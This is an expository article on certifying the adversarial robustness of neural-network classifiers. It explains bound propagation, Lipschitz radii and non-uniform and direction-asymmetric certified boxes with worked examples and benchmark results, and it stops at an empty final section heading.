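# Symmetric and asymmetric robustness certificates for neural networks

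## What a robustness certificate proves, and what "symmetric" means

A robustness certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated region around a given input changes the network's answer. Interest in such proofs dates to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to an image could make a well-trained network misclassify it. Most certificates describe the region by a single radius, which allows the same change to every part of the input, upward or downward. Others allow larger changes to some parts of the input than to others, or larger changes in one direction than in the opposite one. Some guarantee robustness for only one class.

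### Classifiers, attacks and proofs

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and assigns it to one of several classes. For a photograph the features are the brightness values of the pixels. The network computes a score $z_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose the answer at an input $x$ is class $c$. The margin at a nearby input $x'$ is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other:

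$$m(x') = z_c(x') - \max_{j \neq c} z_j(x').$$

As long as the margin stays positive, the answer stays $c$.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example as an input $x' = x + \delta$ that lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, measured in an $\ell_p$ norm, and receives a wrong label. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change $\delta$ is the largest change to any single feature, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a ball, which is round for $\ell_2$ and a cube for $\ell_\infty$. A common setting for small colour photographs is an $\ell_\infty$ ball with $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. This is a convention about what an attacker may do. Zhao points out that it makes the attacker's power explicit but is not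 a theory of which images look alike to people.

An attack is a search of the ball for an adversarial example. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, changes the input in small steps that increase the network's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. If an attack fails, the ball may still contain an adversarial example. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts at $\epsilon = 0.1$. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a "two".

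A certificate replaces the search with a proof that $m(x') > 0$ for every $x'$ in some set around $x$, called a certified region. If the region is a ball, the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball that the method can prove safe. Zhao distinguishes this from the true robust radius, which is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with a different answer. The certified radius is a lower bound on the true one, so a small value may mean that the network is fragile or only that the proof method is weak. A certificate also does not show that the network's answer is correct, because a valid certified region can surround a misclassified input.

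### Soundness and completeness

The program that looks for the proof, called a verifier, takes a network and a region and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A verifier is sound if the network is robust on the region whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the network is robust there. Each property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" if the attack fails is complete, because the attack cannot find an adversarial example where none exists, but it is not sound.

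A certificate must above all be sound, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that give 10 points for a correct result, zero for a time-out, and minus 150 for a wrong result.

Complete methods turn the question into a discrete optimization or logic problem, and their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes. Many work by branch and bound, splitting the problem into smaller cases until a fast method can prove each one. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the competition's winning verifier, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, even though it had 1,000 seconds per question and all six classifiers were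 trained to be easy to certify. On one network, it ran out of time on 14.33% of the questions. Incomplete methods avoid the exponential search by reasoning about a larger but simpler set than the one the network produces, which makes them fast but leaves some robust regions unproved.

The word "sound" describes an algorithm, but the program that implements it may contain errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks with 206 planted adversarial examples that ordinary attacks fail to find, then checked whether verifiers would declare the surrounding regions safe. The test exposed bugs in three established tools, including α,β-CROWN.

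The proof also concerns an ideal network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 in single-precision arithmetic and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such details of the hardware and software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. This shows that a certificate for the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one, but because the attack requires someone to tamper with the network, it is little evidence of how often rounding alone invalidates a certificate.

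### Carrying a box through a network

Most fast sound verifiers use bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Its simplest form is interval bound propagation. The starting point is a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for every input feature. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. Gowal and colleagues describe the incoming box by its midpoint $\mu$ and its vector of half-widths $r$, and compute the outgoing box as

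$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ replaces each weight by its absolute value. The new limits are $\mu' - r'$ and $\mu' + r'$. After the linear step comes an activation function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Since it never decreases as $z$ grows, applying it to the two limits gives the correct new limits.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

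$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2.$$

At the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, the output is $s = 1$. The network becomes a classifier if $s is the score of class B and class A has a constant score of 1.35. The predicted class at this input is then A, with a margin of 0.35.

If each input can now change by up to 0.1, the midpoint is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and both half-widths are 0.1. The linear step gives midpoints 1 and 0 and half-widths 0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron receives a value in $[0.8, 1.2]$ and the second a value in $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and cuts the second to $[0, 0.2]$. Adding them gives $s \in [0.8, 1.4]$. The upper limit exceeds 1.35, so the guaranteed margin is $-0.05$ and the method does not prove robustness.

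The network is in fact robust on this box. For inputs in this range, $s$ equals the larger of $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$, which never exceeds 1.2. Interval propagation got 1.4 by adding the worst cases of the two neurons, but no single input produces both, because the first neuron reaches 1.2 only when $x_2$ is 0.6 and the second reaches 0.2 only when $x_2$ is 0.4. The computed box contains outputs that the network cannot produce. The method is therefore incomplete, but it is still sound because the box includes every output the network can produce.

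Linear relaxations recover part of this loss. They bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so that contributions of opposite sign can still cancel in later layers. The ReLU needs an approximation only when its input may be negative or positive, with limits $l < 0 < u$. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, bound it from above by the straight line with slope $u/(u-l)$ that passes through zero at $l$, and from below by a parallel line through the origin. In the example the upper line gives $h_2 \le 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$. The first neuron is positive throughout, so $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ exactly, and

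$$s \le 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.1 \le 1.3.$$

The guaranteed margin is now 0.05, and the box is a certified region. Repeating both calculations for a general half-width $\epsilon$ shows how the certified radius depends on the method:

| Method | Upper limit on $s$ | Safe for every $\epsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | $1 + 4\epsilon$ | 0.0875 |
| Linear relaxation | $1 + 3\epsilon$ | about 0.117 |
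| Exact maximum | $1 + 2\epsilon$ | 0.175 |

Interval propagation treats the ReLU itself without approximation, and Liu and colleagues find that it can give tighter limits than linear relaxation on networks with few or very narrow layers. Their algorithm therefore computes both sets of limits and keeps the tighter.

Newer verifiers optimize the slopes of the lower lines to get the strongest final bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the remaining looseness to the boxes that these methods still use for intermediate layers. The problem is worst for $\ell_2$ balls, because the corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

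### Three kinds of box

The propagation formulas work even when the input $x$ is not at the midpoint of the starting box or the box has unequal sides. Some of the competition problems that Ladner and colleagues describe use such boxes. One set of sentence classifiers comes with boxes of unequal sides, each the smallest that contains a group of rephrasings of one sentence. Another set of problems gives lower and upper limits for every pixel of an image, taken from the views that a slightly moved camera would record.

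Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks*, write the possible shapes in one formula:

$$\Omega^{(p)}_{\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2}(x) = \{\, x + \epsilon_1 \odot \min(t, 0) + \epsilon_2 \odot \max(t, 0) \;:\; \|t\|_p \le 1 \,\}.$$

The vectors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ hold the downward and upward limits for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The vector $t$ ranges over the unit ball. Its negative entries lower features by at most $\epsilon_1$, and its positive entries raise them by at most $\epsilon_2$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the region is the box from $x - \epsilon_1$ to $x + \epsilon_2$.

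If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ can differ, the region is a direction-asymmetric bound. If $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2$, it is a non-uniform bound, whose size can vary between features but is the same upward and downward for each. Liu and colleagues introduced non-uniform bounds. In two dimensions, their bound is a rectangle under $\ell_\infty$ and an ellipse under $\ell_2$, where earlier methods used a square and a circle. If every entry also equals the same number $\alpha$, the region is a uniform bound, the ordinary ball of radius $\alpha$. Uniform and non-uniform bounds are both centrally symmetric, meaning that if the region contains a change $\delta$, it also contains $-\delta$.

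Each family includes the more restricted ones, so the largest safe box never shrinks as restrictions are removed. How much it grows depends on the network. In the two-neuron example, the uniform box reaches almost 0.175 in each direction. A non-uniform box can allow more change in one feature and less in the other, such as half-widths just under 0.25 and 0.1, but this never increases the area. Setting separate upward and downward limits does increase it, because lowering either input never raises $s$, so both features can fall to 0 while the upward limits stay the same.

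Even plain interval propagation can prove part of this. It certifies the uniform box with half-width 0.08, where it gives $s \le 1.32$. Extending the lower limit of $x_1$ from 0.42 to 0 doesn't change the bound on $s$, because the calculation doesn't use that limit. Choosing good limits for a large network is much harder and requires optimizing over every feature.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1. The classifier outputs 0 up to 0.5 and 1 above it. The input is 0.3, so the decision boundary is 0.2 to the right. A symmetric region can therefore extend only 0.2 in each direction, which gives $[0.1, 0.5]$. With separate limits for each direction, the region is $[0, 0.5]$, which extends 0.3 to the left and 0.2 to the right. The boundary on the right forces the symmetric region to leave out the inputs between 0 and 0.1, even though the classifier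 also outputs 0 for them. Both regions are sound, and in both the distance to the boundary is 0.2, but the wider one also shows which direction the boundary is in.

### Four meanings of "asymmetric"

Authors use "asymmetric" in four largely unrelated senses. Li and colleagues apply it to a region whose upward and downward limits differ, which this report calls a direction-asymmetric bound. In randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input, the word can refer to noise whose scale differs between features, here called anisotropic noise. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) uses it for a guarantee that covers only one class, here called the sensitive class, such as "malicious" in a malware detector. Athavale and colleagues use it for a guarantee over all pairs of nearby inputs that applies whenever the network is confident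 about one input of the pair, while their "symmetric" version applies only when it is confident about both. This report calls these a confidence condition on one input and a confidence condition on both inputs.

A method can be asymmetric in one sense and symmetric in another. The feature-convex networks certify only the sensitive class, but the certified region around each input of that class is an ordinary $\ell_p$ ball. Gaussian noise with a different scale for each feature gives an ellipsoid, which is centrally symmetric however stretched it is. Below, "symmetric" on its own means that the certified region is centrally symmetric.

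## The case for a single symmetric radius

Researchers use a single radius mainly for convenience and security. One number is easy to compute, compare and optimize. The security reason is that an attacker can change an input in any direction, and a ball sets the same distance limit in every direction.

### Searching for the radius

Bound propagation can check a box of a given size but does not directly return the largest safe one. Liu and colleagues observe that if every feature has the same half-width, only one number remains to optimize, so binary search is enough. The program keeps one radius that passed the check and a larger one that failed. It tests the radius halfway between them, then replaces one of the two depending on the result.

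In the two-neuron example, the linear relaxation gives $s \le 1 + 3\epsilon$, and the check passes if this bound is below 1.35. A binary search over radii from 0 to 0.4 first tries 0.2, where the bound is 1.6 and the check fails. It then tries 0.1, where the bound is 1.3 and the check passes. The radii 0.15 and 0.125 fail, and 0.1125 passes. After these five checks, the largest radius that this method can prove lies between 0.1125 and 0.125, and each further check halves the gap.

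The search returns only a radius that has passed the check, so its result is as sound as the check. The search also relies on balls around the same input being nested, so that a network that is robust on one ball is robust on every smaller one. Boxes with a separate width for each feature are not always nested, since one box can be wider than another in one feature and narrower in a different one. Liu and colleagues therefore use gradients to search for these boxes.

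Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the same halving procedure also works, in principle, with a complete verifier. A coarse search may be enough in practice. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) tests each image at 14 radii between 0 and 16/255 and records the largest one at which every margin has a positive lower bound.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

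Some networks need no search. A Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input:

$$\|z(x') - z(x)\|_p \le L\,\|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Take the $\ell_2$ norm and let an attacker add $\delta$ to the input. The vector of scores then moves by a distance of at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. A movement of this length does the most damage if it lowers the predicted class's score and raises one rival's score by equal amounts. Each of the two scores then changes by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, and the gap between them shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$. Therefore

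$$m(x + \delta) \ge m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

and the answer cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Brau and colleagues give the formula for every $\ell_p$ norm. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer multiplies the length of every input change by $\sqrt{2}$, the ReLU never increases it, and adding the two neurons multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so $L = 2$. The margin is 0.35, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $0.35/(2\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.124. The true distance to the boundary is 0.175. The certified radius is smaller because the formula allows for changes in both scores, but the score of class A is constant.

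Multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a very pessimistic $L$ for an ordinary network. Researchers therefore build layers with a constant of at most 1, for example by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, and train the network to have large margins. A certificate then requires only one evaluation of the network. A large margin means little unless $L$ is known, as Brau and colleagues show by comparing the two kinds of network on one small photograph. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The network with $L = 1$ has a certified radius of about 0.24 from a margin of only 0.34.

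An error in $L$ can make the certificate false. The power method, a common way to estimate how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so if it stops too early, $L$ is too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploits flaws in one published certifier, which certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

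The method also suits some architectures better than others. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this restriction because averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the vote can change for any underlying network. Its usual certificate is also a single $\ell_2$ radius.

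### A threat stated in advance

Someone can set a radius as a requirement before seeing the network. "No change of up to 2/255 per pixel may alter the answer" means the same thing for every network. A region whose shape depends on the network may leave out the changes that the network handles badly. For example, the two-neuron network is robust on a box that allows changes of 0.1 in the first feature and almost 0.25 in the second, but that box excludes a change of 0.15 in the first feature, which the largest uniform box covers. This objection does not apply to a region that contains the whole uniform box and extends further in some directions.

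The ball is also a suitable certificate against an attacker who looks for the smallest input change that alters the classification. Only the true robust radius matters to that attacker, because a larger safe distance in other directions does not make the attack harder. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks, called signed distance classifiers, whose score is designed to equal this radius. For such a network, the certified radius is exactly the size of the smallest successful attack.

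A threat can be stated in advance without being symmetric. A rule that pixels may darken by ten brightness steps and brighten by two is as definite as a symmetric one. The stronger reason to use a ball is that if nobody knows which changes an attacker will prefer, there is no basis for allowing more change in one direction than in another.

### Comparing networks and training them

A fixed radius also allows a simple score. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness at $\epsilon$. Unlike an average radius, it cannot rise because a few inputs are extremely robust. *LiST* (2026) sets it beside accuracy under attack:

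$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, the lower and upper bounds on a network's true robust accuracy, can be close. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report a network with a certified accuracy of 35.84% at $\epsilon = 8/255$ and an accuracy of 36.69% under a strong set of attacks. A better verifier could therefore raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points for this network and this region.

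For other networks, the score depends heavily on the verifier. In one experiment in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, a fast verifier certified 14% of inputs and a slower, tighter one certified 22%. Running the fast one first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, partly because the slow verifier often failed to finish. Attacks showed that at most 48% could be certified. The network and the radius were the same throughout, so a fair comparison between networks must also use the same verifier.

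Training can aim directly at the chosen region. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the original inputs. Adversarial training reduces it on the worst inputs that an attack finds in the ball. Certified training instead uses an upper limit on the error over the whole ball, usually from interval bound propagation. Many recent methods combine the last two:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{interval}}.$$

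A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on provability but often lowers accuracy somewhat on unchanged inputs. The target is simpler for networks with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, because an input is certified at $\epsilon$ when its margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$, so training can penalize any margin below that threshold.

Melis and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on attacks alone, then trained a "student" of the same architecture with a loss that combined the teacher's predictions and interval limits. On the photograph collection CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, the teacher had an accuracy of 72.41% under attack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student's accuracy under attack was 68.39%, and its certified accuracy was 65.08%. Accuracy on unchanged images was 88.67% for the teacher and 79.21% for the student.

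### Results at the standard radii

Researchers report most results at a few conventional radii. The table gives strong recent results for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) obtained their results, reported in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, by systematically retuning existing training methods.

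| Images | Radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU network | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz network | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | SortNet, listed by Melis and colleagues |
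| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

At 8/255, the best result comes from SortNet, an older network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting. Progress among ReLU networks has nearly stopped at this radius. Plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 35.35% after retuning, half a point below the best newer result in the table.

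Kaulen and colleagues also warn that many researchers use the test images to choose training settings, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used separate images to choose settings instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The proofs for the individual test images remain valid, but the percentages probably overstate how often certification would succeed on new images.

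For the $\ell_2$ norm, *LipNeXt* (2026) uses radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The choice of radius can change the ranking, as it does for two older networks in the paper's comparison. On CIFAR-10, LOT certifies 64.3% of images at 36/255 and AOL certifies 64.0%, but at 108/255 LOT certifies 36.3% and AOL 49.0%. The LipNeXt network beats both at the two smaller radii, but AOL remains ahead at the largest. Readers cannot compare these figures with those in the table, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ cube at 2/255 lie at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 111/255, outside all three balls.

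### Regions that are already lopsided

The annual verification competition uses many of these standard balls. Ladner and colleagues describe $\ell_\infty$ problems with radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 for image classifiers. But the competition's file format also allows input constraints that don't form a ball. Problems for a large image network range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. For a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components, some problems change 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40% and hold the rest fixed.

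The sentence classifiers with boxes fitted to groups of rephrasings account for 1,080 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 questions in that track, so it must have solved at least 871 of the 1,080. Modern verifiers can thus routinely check a box with unequal sides once someone has specified it. Lipschitz certificates are less flexible, because the formula always produces a ball in the norm that defines the constant.

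Even a standard $\ell_\infty$ ball around an image often becomes asymmetric before verification begins, because programs commonly clip it to the valid range of pixel values. After clipping, a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one can only get darker. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, the interval for a black pixel is $[0, 0.3]$ instead of $[-0.3, 0.3]$. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so most of its pixels have intervals that extend in only one direction.

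Clipping can also determine whether a certificate exists. Suppose the two features of the two-neuron network are pixel values between 0 and 1, and take the input $(0, 0.9)$, where $s = 0.9$ and the answer is class A. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the unclipped box contains $(0.25, 1.15)$, where $s = 1.4$ and the answer is class B, but no pixel can have a value of 1.15. The clipped box runs from 0 to 0.25 in the first feature and from 0.65 to 1 in the second. Interval bound propagation gives $s \le 1.25$ over this box, which proves the box safe. A paper would still report this as robustness at radius 0.25, although the box the verifier checked is a direction-asymmetric bound. Its shape depends only on the input, the radius and the valid range, so anyone can compute it before examining the network.

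## The case for separate limits on each feature and direction

A ball around an input can grow only until it meets the nearest decision boundary. Under a uniform bound, one sensitive feature therefore limits the change allowed in all the others, and one dangerous direction limits the change allowed in the opposite direction. The case for separate limits is that a single radius understates how much change the network tolerates elsewhere, and the understatement can be arbitrarily large. In another example from Li and colleagues, a classifier calls a number large if it is above 100. The symmetric region around the input 101 runs only from 100 to 102, although every larger number also gets the same label.

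### What one sensitive feature costs

A linear classifier shows the size of the effect. Suppose the margin at the input is $m$, and raising feature $i$ by one unit changes the margin by $a_i$. In a box with half-widths $r_i$, the worst change lowers the margin by $\sum_i |a_i|\,r_i$, so the box is safe as long as this sum stays below $m$. If all half-widths are equal, they can reach $m/\sum_i |a_i|$. If they can differ, the box with the largest volume has

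$$r_i = \frac{m}{n\,|a_i|},$$

where $n$ is the number of features. Each feature then uses up an equal share of the margin.

For a linear classifier with two features, weights of 9 and 1, and a margin of 1, the largest uniform box has a half-width of 0.1. The largest non-uniform box has half-widths of about 0.056 and 0.5, and 2.8 times the area. It is narrower along the sensitive feature but five times as wide along the other. If the two weights were equal, the boxes would be the same. Separate limits for each direction can enlarge the box further, because each feature in a linear classifier can lower the margin in only one direction. The limit in the other direction can extend to the edge of the valid range without using any margin.

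Liu and colleagues point out that the best box for a linear classifier has the same shape for every input, because the classifier's weights are the same everywhere. In a deep network the sensitivities vary with the input, so a program has to search for the best box.

### Searching with one half-width per feature

Liu and colleagues look for the non-uniform bound with the largest volume. They minimize

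$$-\sum_i \log r_i$$

subject to the condition that, everywhere in the box, the score of the predicted class exceeds every other score by at least a small constant $\delta$. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the half-widths, but computers handle it much better. For an image with 784 pixels and half-widths of 0.03, the product is about $10^{-1194}$, which is far too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. The logarithm also keeps every half-width above zero, because $-\log r_i$ grows without limit as $r_i$ shrinks.

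The difficulty is the condition on the scores. Checking it exactly means finding the true range of the network's outputs over the box, which is generally intractable. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the true scores by the limits from bound propagation. If $l_c$ is the guaranteed lower limit on the score of the predicted class $c$ and $u_j$ the guaranteed upper limit on the score of a rival class $j$, the new condition is

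$$l_c - u_j \ge \delta \quad \text{for every } j \neq c.$$

This is stricter than the original, since the two limits may belong to different inputs in the box. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalizes neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, states a theorem with essentially the same condition for any input region, so the reasoning does not require a symmetric region.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows what the replacement does. Its input is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the answer is safe while the score $s$ stays below 1.35. With half-widths $r_1$ and $r_2$, the linear relaxation gives

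$$s \le 1 + 2r_1 + r_2.$$

Ignoring $\delta$, the box passes if $2r_1 + r_2 \le 0.35$. The largest such box has $r_1 = 0.0875$ and $r_2 = 0.175$, and its area is 12.5% larger than that of the largest uniform box provable with the same relaxation. This gain comes entirely from the proof method, because unequal half-widths do not increase the area of the largest box on which the network is truly robust. The relaxation is looser when the first feature varies, so the search gives that feature a smaller half-width.

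To find such a box in a large network, the program uses the derivatives of the output limits with respect to the half-widths, which show which half-widths it can increase with little loss of margin. In the example they are 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so widening the first uses up the margin twice as fast. Liu and colleagues compute the derivatives by backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, applied to the half-widths instead of the weights. In a deep network the derivatives change as the box grows, because the slopes of the relaxation depend on the limits of each neuron. The program therefore changes the half-widths in small steps and recomputes the limits after each one. The same search would work with any other bounding method whose limits are differentiable.

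### The augmented Lagrangian method

Gradient descent on its own ignores constraints, so a simple remedy is to add a penalty to the objective whenever the box fails the check. The amount by which the box passes or fails against class $j$ is $v_j = l_c - u_j - \delta$. The penalty is $\frac{\rho}{2} v_j^2$ when $v_j$ is negative, and zero otherwise. The optimized box usually still fails slightly, because the gain from a little extra volume outweighs a small penalty. A very large $\rho$ would reduce the failure but make the problem numerically unstable.

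The augmented Lagrangian method adds a second term, whose coefficient $\lambda_j$ works like a price on violating the constraint, and adjusts that price after every round. Liu and colleagues minimize

$$-\sum_i \log r_i + \lambda^{\top}(v - y) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|v - y\|_2^2$$

over the half-widths and a vector $y \ge 0$. The vector $y$ absorbs any surplus margin, so the program pays no penalty for passing the check comfortably. For given half-widths, the best choice is $y = \max(0, v + \lambda/\rho)$, which leaves only the half-widths for gradient descent. At the end of the round, the program replaces $\lambda$ by $\lambda + \rho(v - y)$ and starts again. Each remaining violation makes the next one more expensive, so $\rho$ can stay moderate.

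In the two-neuron example, only class B can overtake class A, so $v = 0.35 - 2r_1 - r_2$. With $\rho = 100$ and an exact solution in every round, the first three rounds give:

| Round | $\lambda$ at the start | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.2000 | −0.0500 |
| 2 | −5.00 | 0.0890 | 0.1781 | −0.0062 |
| 3 | −5.62 | 0.0877 | 0.1754 | −0.0008 |

The first round is the plain penalty method, and its box exceeds the permitted total by 0.05. By the third round the excess is below 0.001, but the box still fails the check. Liu and colleagues therefore end with a loop that multiplies all half-widths by 0.99 until the box passes. Here one multiplication is enough, giving half-widths of 0.0868 and 0.1737 and a small positive $v$.

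To keep the search stable on real networks, the program writes each half-width as a square, $r_i = \zeta_i^2$, and optimizes $\zeta_i$, so no half-width can become negative. It also limits the length of the gradient, which can otherwise become very large when the half-widths are small or $\rho$ is large.

### Amoeba: separate limits upward and downward

Li and colleagues built a program called Amoeba that gives each feature a downward limit $r_i^-$ and an upward limit $r_i^+$, the entries of the vectors $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ in their general formula. The side of the box in feature $i$ has length $r_i^- + r_i^+$, so the objective becomes

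$$\min\; -\sum_i \log\left(r_i^- + r_i^+\right).$$

The program then uses the same augmented Lagrangian method and the same kind of final loop, which shrinks both sets of limits by a common factor.

Amoeba also changes how the limits pass through a convolutional layer. Such a layer slides a small filter across an image and reuses the same few weights at every position. Liu and colleagues propose to rewrite it as an ordinary layer with a large, mostly empty weight matrix. A single filter with nine weights, applied to a 28 × 28 image without changing its size, would become a matrix with 614,656 entries. Li and colleagues instead split the filter $W$ into its positive part $W_+$ and its negative part $W_-$, and apply each part directly to the limits. If the incoming values lie between $l$ and $u$, the outgoing values lie between

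$$\mathrm{Conv}(l, W_+) + \mathrm{Conv}(u, W_-) + b$$

and

$$\mathrm{Conv}(u, W_+) + \mathrm{Conv}(l, W_-) + b.$$

A weight's output is highest at the upper limit of its input if the weight is positive and at the lower limit if it is negative, so each formula combines the worst cases. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small patch, so its lower limit is the largest of the patch's lower limits and its upper limit is the largest of the upper limits. This method is interval bound propagation, written with lower and upper limits instead of midpoints and half-widths.

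For the two-neuron network, these rules give

$$s \le 1 + 2r_1^+ + r_2^+ + r_2^-.$$

The downward limit of the first feature could again grow without bound, because Li and colleagues' optimization problem does not include the valid range of the features. If the feature cannot go below zero, the box with the largest area has $r_1^+ = 0$, so maximizing volume alone does not guarantee any room in the most dangerous direction. Liu's objective cannot produce a zero limit, because every half-width must stay positive in both directions.

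Setting $r_i^- = r_i^+$ gives Liu's problem. The objective differs only by the constant $n \log 2$, which does not affect the best box. If all limits must also be equal, the problem becomes finding the largest uniform bound.

Removing these restrictions never shrinks the largest safe box, but Amoeba does not always find a larger box than Liu's program. Amoeba uses only interval limits, while Liu's program uses the tighter of interval limits and linear relaxation for each neuron. Amoeba can therefore reject a non-uniform box that Liu's program proves safe, even though Amoeba allows a larger family of boxes. A fair test of separate directional limits has to compute the output limits the same way in both programs.

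The two groups also disagree about how similar the boxes are from one input to another. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.977 between the half-widths for different digit images on one network, and 0.996 after adversarial training. They suggest using the common shape to guide the search around a new image. Li and colleagues object that a few large entries dominate cosine similarity, while the shapes differ mainly in the small ones. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must move to become another. On an adversarially trained convolutional network, the average distance between boxes was 0.0573, compared with 0.045 for images of different digits. For most fully connected networks, adversarial training made the shapes more alike, so a common starting shape may still help there.

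### Why the result is sound but incomplete

As in the binary search for a radius, whether the certificate is valid depends only on the final check, so a poor gradient or a bad value of $\rho$ can make the box smaller but can't make the proof false. The final loop eventually succeeds if the original input has a margin above $\delta$, because the output limits approach the true scores as the box shrinks to a point.

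The method is incomplete because many safe boxes fail the stricter condition on the output limits. In the two-neuron example, the linear relaxation rejects the box with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.2 because its bound is 1.4, although the true maximum is 1.3. Gradient descent can also stop at a box that is only locally optimal. Li and colleagues argue that an exact solution would be at least as hard as exact symmetric certification, which is NP-complete.

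### Shrinking a box with linear programs

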